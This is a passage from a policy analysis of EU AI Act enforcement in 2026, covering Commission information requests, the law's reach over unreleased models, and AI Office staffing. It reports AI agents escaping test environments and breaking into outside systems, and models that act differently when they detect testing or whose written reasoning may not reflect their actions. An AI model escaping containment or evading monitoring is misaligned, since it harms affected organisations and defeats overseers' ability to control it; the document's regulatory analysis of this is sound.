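The EU's written rules were thus ahead of the American ones, but a reporting duty works only for incidents that someone notices. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and outside researchers exposed the wiki takeover and the RubyGems attack. The AI Office doesn't seem to have discovered any of the five incidents. It was never likely to, because it can't see what models do inside a company's test systems. Developers can, but the wiki case suggests that they can miss a great deal.

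### The first formal requests

The Commission issued its first requests for information on 24 August 2026 without naming the companies that received them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

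Regnier described two strands of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The copyright strand was probably larger. Euractiv reports that "more than 30" companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, but says only that some developers of the most advanced models received requests. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions, so much of the August round was an attempt to collect overdue information.

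On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they protect the buildings and hardware that house it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company can answer the last question only if it has a monitoring system to describe, so the AI Office could learn something from even a routine reply.

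Mätzler, whose firm dealt with the requests, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. It also expected companies to have written their documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. It asked providers of models with systemic risk further questions about their extra duties.

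The companies with the most advanced models may have received the fewest questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that most requests went to companies not in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, and neither company immediately answered Euractiv's questions.

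This is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it fits the Commission's stated preference for dialogue over formal powers. If a company already explains its safeguards in meetings, a letter asking about them may add little. But a formal request has an advantage over a conversation because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading written answer. In August, the Commission may have had less protection against being misled by the companies whose models had just broken into other people's systems than by much smaller companies.

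The Commission had also strengthened the AI Office before sending the letters. It was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These additions would matter more once the replies arrived, because the Office would need staff to read answers from dozens of companies and decide which were inadequate.

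### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On 11 September, the day researchers published their findings on RubyGems, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He had already complained that an incident report was "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the company's plans. The Commission was still in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and had announced no formal step against either.

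Four weeks later the AI Office had moved to formal requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on 9 October, along with Virkkunen's call for companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Stanciuc, it wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

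This is the clearest case so far of the AI Office turning to compulsion because dialogue had not produced enough. It also shows how long dialogue can last. Officials said on 31 July that the companies had briefed them, and the formal requests became public ten weeks later. By then, OpenAI was already moving beyond the models whose behaviour the requests concerned. It had released GPT-5.6 in July, and ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

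In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur, whose article Uuk summarises, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It was sensible to ask about the number of incidents, because further cases had kept coming to light since July, some of them months old, and officials had no reason to assume that the list was complete.

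The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers, often with the help of another AI, look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That method becomes less useful if the written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

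Of the questions the Commission has asked, this one probably matters most for 2027. The others mostly concern companies' existing safeguards or past incidents. If monitoring is becoming harder, developers will miss more incidents and report fewer, even if they fully intend to comply. A fall in reports could then mean either that models had become safer or that companies were missing more incidents. The AI Office would need to know which before it relied on the numbers.

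| Request | Recipients | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 August 2026 | More than 30 companies, mostly unnamed | Copyright and training data; for some, security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| Public by 9 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer breaches and any effect on EU organisations |
| Reported in November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, changes to safety practices, whether new models are harder to monitor |

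Officials have also been following the trend behind the forecasts. On 16 November, the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, an overview of recent technology that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research and development. Uuk does not describe its sources. The overview may have used only public documents, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which any careful reader could find. But if it used Model Reports or companies' replies, the reporting rules were already giving the AI Office some warning of faster progress.

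### No case yet

In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The people who expected proceedings to open by January suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report. The case would then centre on the companies' preparation, so the Commission would not have to treat the break-in itself as the offence. This would also make it easier to fine OpenAI for a breach from July. However, the Act exempts much research and testing before release, and the companies' lawyers would certainly raise this.

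The AI Office has not publicly followed up on the replies with an evaluation either. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra come closest, but the Commission has not presented them as a compulsory evaluation under the AI Act. The Commission may also have taken steps without announcing them. Companies might prefer to keep a structured dialogue or a request for access quiet, and the Commission has been reluctant to name even the recipients of its letters.

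### Prompt action or questions without consequences?

The Commission has started quickly by its usual standards. It took three weeks to send its first requests, whereas it questioned X about seven weeks after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, that will be two to three months after the October requests, compared with about two months for X. Frontier AI is at least as hard to investigate as a social network, and the officials were using the law for the first time.

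The Commission prefers dialogue, but it has also used formal requests, the first of its powers, when companies gave it too little information. It did so when questions about copyright went unanswered and when OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures fell short. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, AFP described the August requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation, and the preparations reported in December suggest that this was right.

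A less flattering reading is that companies have so far faced no consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards after the July breaches, before the Commission had sent them any known formal question. There is no public evidence that a developer has delayed a release, changed a test or withdrawn a feature because the AI Office required it. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine only after that.

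In the same open letter in November, the civil society groups that want the EU to verify developers' claims also asked its leaders to make sure that more would follow. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which work on AI policy, addressed the letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply in 2026 because the latest models, led by Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems.

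The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed, and argued that strict enforcement would benefit European companies. The European Council cannot order the Commission to fine OpenAI, but it can give the Commission political support against pressure from Washington, and governments can help with money and staff. Writing to national leaders was therefore reasonable if the signatories thought the Commission lacked confidence more than legal power.

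Their case for escalation is stronger for evaluations than for fines. A fine imposed now, before officials have understood the replies, would probably fail in court, and the AI Office would learn nothing from it about the next model. Inadequate answers would be enough to begin an evaluation, which would give the Office information that doesn't depend on a company's own account. An evaluation would also show whether the new staff can test a frontier model, which is better to find out before an emergency.

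Four months is too short to judge the requests empty, and the first reading fits the evidence better so far. The Commission has taken the easy steps quickly but has not yet taken one that a large developer would fight. If it opens proceedings by the end of January, it will roughly match its pace with X. If it is still only sending questions in the spring of 2027, and the companies have replaced the models it asked about, the second reading will be much harder to reject.

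## Would the rules reveal a capability jump before a model is released?

The rules would probably not reveal a capability jump before release unless the developer volunteered the news or the AI Office asked the right question at the right time. A model that overtook human AI researchers in 2027 would first do its most important work inside the company that built it. The AI Office learns what a model can do mainly from the Model Report, which is due only when the company places the model on the EU market. Until then, officials can expect to know that a large model exists and roughly how much computing power went into it.

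Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the months before a model is released. The answer affects whether a company must assess the risks of a model that only its own staff use, and whether it can refuse to answer questions about that model.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer releases a smaller version of Agent-3 four months after Agent-3 surpasses the best human engineers at coding. Real gaps have been both longer and shorter. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis of whether the Act covers such use. Anthropic's staff began using versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model was finished, during the late stages of training.

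For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to Pistillo, METR found that these models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If that gap lasts through 2027, the AI Office will never be far behind the companies' internal models.

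But a company with a model that could replace its researchers would have new reasons to delay releasing it. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for the model's research, and a release shows rivals what is possible. Revenue and competition are reasons to release sooner, and so far they have usually outweighed the reasons to wait. The length of the delay also matters more as progress speeds up. At double the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, a two-month delay covers four months of progress at the earlier speed, and a six-month delay covers a year.

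Internal models already help build their successors. Google DeepMind built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve on its Gemini models and used it to improve its data centres, chip designs and the training of Gemini. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", and OpenAI would be the first to use such a model.

### What the AI Office receives before a release

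The earliest document is the Article 52 notification, which a provider must normally submit within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. A developer that decides on 4 January to train a model with 10^27 FLOP would have to notify the Commission by 18 January, months before anyone could know what the model can do.

The compute figure would not help officials much. The leading models of 2027 will all be far above the threshold, and a routine upgrade could have the same compute figure as a model that outdoes human researchers.

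A jump in capability might also happen without a notification. If a company reached superhuman research ability through several months of reinforcement learning on a base model it had already notified the Commission about, the Commission would count the result as the same model, and Article 52 would not require another notification.

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice have further obligations to the AI Office. They must finalize their Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market, then give the AI Office access within five business days. The framework must define tiers of risk and estimate when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. If a company's tiers for loss of control cover the automation of AI research, officials would have the company's own forecast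 of the jump. That would be one of the most useful parts of the regime, but the forecast could become outdated because a company need only reassess its framework every 12 months unless something requires it sooner.

The Model Report comes last, and signatories must provide it by the time they place the model on the EU market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The Code does not set aside time for the AI Office to read the report before customers get the model, nor does it give the Office the power to approve or refuse a release.

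Pistillo points out that a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report could therefore describe half a year of automated research, but only after that research had happened.

Updated reports on released models offer an indirect clue about unreleased ones. For its most capable models on the EU market, a signatory must normally send an updated report at least every six months, and also when it has good reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds. If a company plans to use an unreleased model to improve last year's model, the next update on the older model should mention this. However, the Code requires only a "high-level description", and a single vague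 sentence might be enough.

| Document | When the AI Office should have it | What it could reveal about an unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of the provider learning that it will | That the model exists, and its training compute |
| Safety and Security Framework | Settled within four weeks of notification and two weeks before EU release; access within five business days | When the company expects to pass its highest risk tier |
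| Model Report | By EU release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Abilities, risks and past internal use |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of an update; normally every six months for the most capable models on the market | Possibly that a newer model is helping to improve an older one |

Of the items in this table, the Act itself requires only the notification. The rest come from the Code, so companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, do not have to submit them to the AI Office on these dates.

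### Incident deadlines

The reports due soonest are about accidents, and the Code sets their deadlines by the kind of harm. The Next Web gives the deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and other serious harm, and the Code has separate ones for deaths and for harm to critical infrastructure.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
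| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. While the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission's reporting template follows the same part of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing the form does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies less nervous about reporting early.

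These deadlines are short enough to be useful even in a year of very fast AI progress. But they apply to incidents that cause harm, and a sudden gain in ability may not harm anyone. If a model designs better training methods all summer and does exactly what its developer wants, the company has no incident to report.

The law is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, although officials knew of the attack and were in contact with the company. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the same breach to argue for stronger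 information-sharing rules, since it came from an internal evaluation that involved an unreleased model.

### Does the Act cover a model that only its developer uses?

The simplest reading of the Act is that the rules would not reveal a capability jump before release. Chapter V applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, a developer has no obligations under the Act for an unreleased model, however capable it is.

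Recital 97 in the Act's preamble makes this harder to maintain. Under it, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawmakers then added that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but in the next sentence they excluded models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The Commission and OpenAI could therefore each cite the recital in a dispute over whether the duties apply before release.

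The Commission reads the recital broadly. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption for internal processes does not cover any model with systemic risk. In a later set of answers, the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties". If a model wrote the training code for its developer's next commercial product, the developer would have difficulty arguing that this use was not essential.

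Pistillo reaches the same result with a more careful argument. Before a model can do much research, its developer has to connect it to code, tools and computing power, which means building an AI system around it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The duties for models would then begin when staff start to use the system, even if the public never sees it.

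This argument works best for a company that uses the model in Europe, but an American developer might use it only in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if employees in an EU office used the model or its output, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have staff in Dublin. But a company that wanted to stay outside the Act could block access for its European staff.

The argument also depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and the Act's articles apply to models placed on the market. Pistillo acknowledges that if "placing on the market" included a company's own business use, little would distinguish it from "putting into service", which the Act treats separately.

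Pistillo's best policy argument is that excluding internal models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of a narrow, fairly weak AI system but not its most capable model. This might well persuade a court, since EU judges consider a law's purpose. Still, lawmakers could have mentioned internal use explicitly, as California did in Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

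### Research on a model and research by a model

Article 2(8) exempts training, testing and other work on a model before it is put to use. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be doing research, not just being researched, so Pistillo argues that the exemption ends once a company deploys a model internally, even if the model's task is to improve AI.

The company could then rely on Article 2(6), which excludes AI built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to distinguish the two. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to a pilot plant or full production.

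If this comparison were applied to AI, both scale and purpose would matter. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it looks like science, while getting more work out of the company's chips or repairing the training process for its next product looks like product development. An AI workforce that filled a data centre and designed a commercial successor would count as product development in both scale and purpose.

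The comparison has limits. Scientific projects can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development. A new training method could be published as a discovery in June and used in a product by September. Even so, a company that intended to sell its model would struggle to claim that research was the model's "sole purpose". For a leading developer, Article 2(6) is probably a weaker defence than not having placed the model on the EU market yet.

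### What signatories promised to do before release

The Code goes further than the undisputed parts of the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks along a model's "entire" lifecycle, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a signatory whose model became a better researcher than its staff should assess the risks before relying on it.

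However, the company would not have to send the results to the AI Office at that stage. It could carry out a thorough assessment in May and include it in a Model Report the following February. Until then, the AI Office would see the assessment only if it asked for it.

The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a model's legal duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That makes sense for a model that a company eventually sells in the EU, because it stops the company from leaving its risk assessment until the week before launch. It's less clear how the duties apply to a model that the company only uses internally. Pistillo warns against confusing the two situations, since early duties for a covered model do not prove that the Act covers a model nobody releases. Whether the law applies to a model in May,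 for example, could depend on a release decision that the company will not make until November.

The Commission's broad definition of a model would help it in the common case where the new researcher is a heavily retrained version of a model the company already sells in the EU. Under that definition, the model is already on the market. The developer could argue that Article 2(8) protects the unreleased version, but it could hardly claim to owe no duties for the model. The definition spares the company a new notification, but it would also strengthen the Commission's claim to ask how the company uses the model internally.

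### How lawyers read the 2026 incidents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made this a practical question. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped, as Bot Mutiny reports from a Euronews article. An unnamed Commission official disagreed in the same article, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

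The text gives the Commission some support. According to MLex (2026), the research exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, though it is unclear how this applies to a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus. He compared the problem to product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He said that with AI, regulators may need to look at what the company did to prevent the escape instead of accepting that it never intended one.

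Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. But the powers he listed were for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what happens before a model reaches the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab would rather hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises in the Code. He noted that a company can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down one model and moved to another.

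The laboratory comparison works reasonably well for accidents but badly for capability jumps. A model that doubles the speed of research but stays inside the company never reaches the EU market, so the official's test would give the AI Office no reason to act. The test is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the duties start with pre-training. Both can hold only if companies have duties during development that the Commission doesn't intend to enforce until a model leaves the lab. A company racing its rivals would probably treat that as permission to delay compliance.

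A formal case about risk assessment during internal research, like the one Stanciuc describes, could clarify this. If the Commission won, its powers would cover the internal phase generally, whether or not a model had escaped. The courts are very unlikely to settle the question before 2028, so companies and officials will have to act without an answer in 2027.

The AI Office has started asking about what happens inside AI companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the office's first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported.

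### A hypothetical model in 2027

In a hypothetical example, an American company that has signed the Code and already sells older models in the EU starts a new pre-training run in January 2027. It finishes training at the end of April and finds that the model is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The company uses it internally for six months, releases it in the United States on 1 November, and brings it to the EU on 1 February 2028. The company expects from the start to sell the model in the EU, so it notifies the Commission on time. No serious incident occurs.

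| Month | Inside the company | What the AI Office would know | What it could learn only by asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Pre-training starts | Notification with a compute estimate | What the company expects the model to do |
| February | Training continues | The company's framework, with its forecast for passing its highest risk tier | The evidence behind the forecast |
| March | Early tests show unusual research ability | Nothing new | The test results |
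| April | Training ends; the model outdoes the best human researchers | Nothing new | The full evaluations |
| May | Staff hand over research tasks | Nothing new | What the model can access, and who monitors it |
| June | The model chooses most experiments | Perhaps a hint in an updated report on an older model | How much research AI is doing |
| July | Training starts on a successor that the model designed | Notification of the successor's compute | Who or what designed it |
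| August | The company's older products improve | Updated Model Reports on those products | How the company achieved the gains |
| September | The company prepares an American release | Press reports, if anyone leaks | The planned safeguards |
| October | Internal use continues | Nothing new | Near misses that fell short of an incident |
| November | Release in the United States | Whatever the company publishes there | Anything the company left out |
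| December 2027 | The company prepares the EU release | What American customers report | Whether the EU version will differ |
| January 2028 | Final checks before the EU release | Any revised framework, two weeks before release | Unfinished parts of the risk assessment |
| February 2028 | Release in the EU | Model Report, including past internal use | The raw data behind it |

The AI Office would get its first full account of the model nine months after training finished. If full automation made progress two to three times faster, as Tom Davidson expects, those nine months would bring as much progress as 18 to 27 months did before, and a successor might already be doing the research when officials read the account.

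July might be the AI Office's best chance to notice a capability jump from the documents alone. A second notification six months after the first would suggest that the company was moving quickly. Large developers often have several models in progress, so the notification would not prove this, but it would be a good reason to ask the company.

Small changes to the example could greatly change what the AI Office learns and when. If the company planned to sell the model only outside the EU, it could argue that it was not the model's provider under the Act, and it might not make even the January notification. If it released the model everywhere after two months, the AI Office would have a Model Report around the start of July. If the model broke into another company's server in June, a signatory that accepted the Commission's reading would report it within five days. The questions that followed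 might uncover the rest, so the AI Office could find out sooner than if nothing had gone wrong.

The company could also tell the AI Office voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of the 2026 incidents. It might do so to build trust or to avoid a more difficult conversation with the Office later. Worried employees could use the Commission's whistleblower channel, but a regulator can't rely on either kind of disclosure.

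The AI Office can choose to ask for information. The company in the example already sells models in the EU, so the Commission can send it a request under Article 91. The company's lawyers might reply that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model, but it would be harder for them to refuse to explain how the company assesses the risks of its existing models, or whether a newer model now helps to train and monitor them. Those answers could reveal much of what is missing from the middle of the table.

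The timing of a request would matter as much as its wording. February would be too early, because the company wouldn't yet know what it had built. But officials would at least know from the January notification that a large run was under way, and they could ask when it was due to finish. A request in May with a two-week deadline could get them the evaluation results eight months before the Model Report.

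## What is still missing, and what could delay or hasten it?

The Commission has its legal powers and procedures but is short of staff, and it expects to hire more people during 2027. It has announced no compulsory test of a frontier model and mostly has to trust what companies report. It has set no date for an evaluation or for independent checks, and a court ruling on the new rules is unlikely before 2028.

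People will argue about whether the regime was mature in time unless they agree beforehand on what counts as mature. The table lists seven proposed signs of maturity that an outsider could check, provided the Commission announces its evaluations.

| Mark | Met by 6 December 2026? | When to expect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal powers in force | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Done |
| Procedures adopted | Yes, since 10 August 2026 | Done |
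| Enough staff, taken here as 160 people supervising general-purpose models | No, about 72 | About 110 by the end of 2027 if the Commission fills every planned post; 160 by 2030 if it follows outside advice |
| A completed compulsory evaluation of a frontier model | None announced | March to May 2027 if one starts in January |
| Independent verification of companies' claims | No | No date; a workshop in January 2027 |
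| A first binding decision | No | Late April 2027 for commitments, 2028 for a fine |
| A court ruling | No | 2028 at the earliest |

The dates for an evaluation, a decision and a ruling are estimates, not promises by the Commission. They assume that it acts in January 2027 and then works about as fast as it has under other laws.

The AI Office would need people who understand a model's test results to recognise a jump in capability, but it could do so without ever having fined anybody. A decision and a court ruling would help by showing companies which questions about unreleased models they have to answer.

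### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the AI Office's staff seem to conflict. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in mid-2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a more detailed count given by a Commission official on 30 July, with 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a total of 71 for those two units.

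The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" are almost certainly for the same safety unit at slightly different times, perhaps with different rules about whom to count. About a quarter of the AI Office works on the safety of advanced models, another quarter works on compliance, and the rest does other work, such as helping European companies adopt AI. The safety and compliance units, which enforce the rules, have 71 or 72 people in total, or roughly two for each company that received a request for information in August.

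The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office on 31 July as already expanding by that number, but the official who spoke to Soares said the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. Parliament gave the budget final approval in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), so recruitment can go ahead if the negotiated budget still includes the posts.

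With every post filled, the two units would have about 110 people. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November open letter, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. If that target covers both units, growing steadily from 72 in mid-2026 would take about 20 extra people a year, and the planned posts would put the Commission slightly ahead of that pace. However, the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, up to three years before the target date. If that forecast is right, the AI Office will have less than 70% of Pour Demain's recommended minimum staff at that point, even if it fills every planned post.

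### Why hiring is slow

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported around September 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have made about 160. Ten months later it had 145, a net gain of about two people a month. At that rate, adding 38 would take 19 months, so a recruitment drive that began in January 2027 would end in the summer of 2028.

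Pay is one obstacle to recruitment. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, whereas technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grew much faster. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and it can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. But the institute has no law to enforce, so all its technical staff can concentrate on understanding models.

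The AI Office has still attracted good people. Its safety unit includes Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Virkkunen said that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That background suits the incidents of 2026 well, but judging whether a model can do AI research by itself requires somewhat different experience, and AI companies pay the most to keep people who have it.

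The Commission has now filled both of the senior posts that worried critics in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had found a head of AI safety about 18 months after setting up the Office. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty when Euronews (2025) asked about it the following May. The Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment to it only in the summer of 2026, as enforcement began.

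Abate is a professor of verification and control, which uses mathematics to establish how a system will behave, including when chance plays a part. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, as well as work on testing and innovation. The job advertisement described the role as strongly focused on evaluating models, so he should be closely involved if the Office runs its first compulsory evaluation in 2027.

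### What the Scientific Panel adds

The Commission can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts without hiring them as officials. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), up to a fifth of them can come from outside the EU and its closest European partners, so the panel partly avoids the citizenship rule. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. Panel members serve two-year terms and have other jobs, so they can advise and join evaluations but cannot replace full-time staff.

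A qualified alert from the panel needs the support of 31 of the 60 members and must set out the facts and reasons behind their concern. But 20 members can ask the Commission to send a company a request for information, if they show that it is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office may refuse. For 2027, such a request could be more useful than an alert, because outsiders will usually suspect a capability jump well before they can prove one. Twenty members could, for example, ask the Commission to obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in November.

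The panel is already contributing less formally. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement. Afterwards the panel supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November its members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work, from model evaluations to biological risks. They are therefore still planning their work, while some forecasters think the event they should watch for is about a year away.

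### Checking what companies report

Independent verification is the least complete of the milestones the Commission could reach on its own. The AI Office receives companies' evaluation results but has no regular way to confirm them, which is why the signatories of the November open letter asked the EU to build that capacity.

The nearest dated step is an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* says the workshop will cover "embedded evaluation", in which outside experts work within an AI company for an extended period with access like an employee's. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best recent example. The AI Office is asking whether such evaluators should get access to models that only staff use, records of what those models do, and advance notice of new training methods. That access would cover the months before a release, when the AI Office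 otherwise learns very little.

It also raises the questions of who should be allowed to do this work, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings. One suggestion is that a report should state what the company removed and whether this affects the conclusions. Such a rule would not have revealed the redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but the AI Office could have seen where it needed to ask for more.

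The AI Office has already held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator competent and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but the workshop created no duties for anyone. Establishing a regular system of outside evaluation would require companies' agreement, a revised Code, or a series of compulsory evaluations. Compulsory evaluations need no new law, since the Commission can already demand employee-level access for an evaluation and appoint outside experts to use it. Voluntary arrangements would be quicker to start, but a company could decide not to invite back evaluators who criticized it.

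### Standards and the review of the Code

The EU is unlikely to have a harmonised standard for the most advanced AI models before 2028. A harmonised standard is an official technical standard that gives anyone who follows it a presumption of compliance with the Act. Until one exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems, and even those standards came late enough to help postpone the rules for such systems. A standard for the most advanced models would be most useful for supervising companies such as Meta that refused to sign the Code, because it would give them and the AI Office an agreed way to measure compliance.

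A review of the Code is more realistic. One is due at least every two years, so the first should come by about the summer of 2027. The original Code took around ten months to write and was finished late. If the AI Office waits until that summer and the revision takes as long, new commitments would arrive in the spring of 2028. The Office could start sooner, since the Act directs it to encourage reviews and sets no earliest date for them.

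### What could delay enforcement

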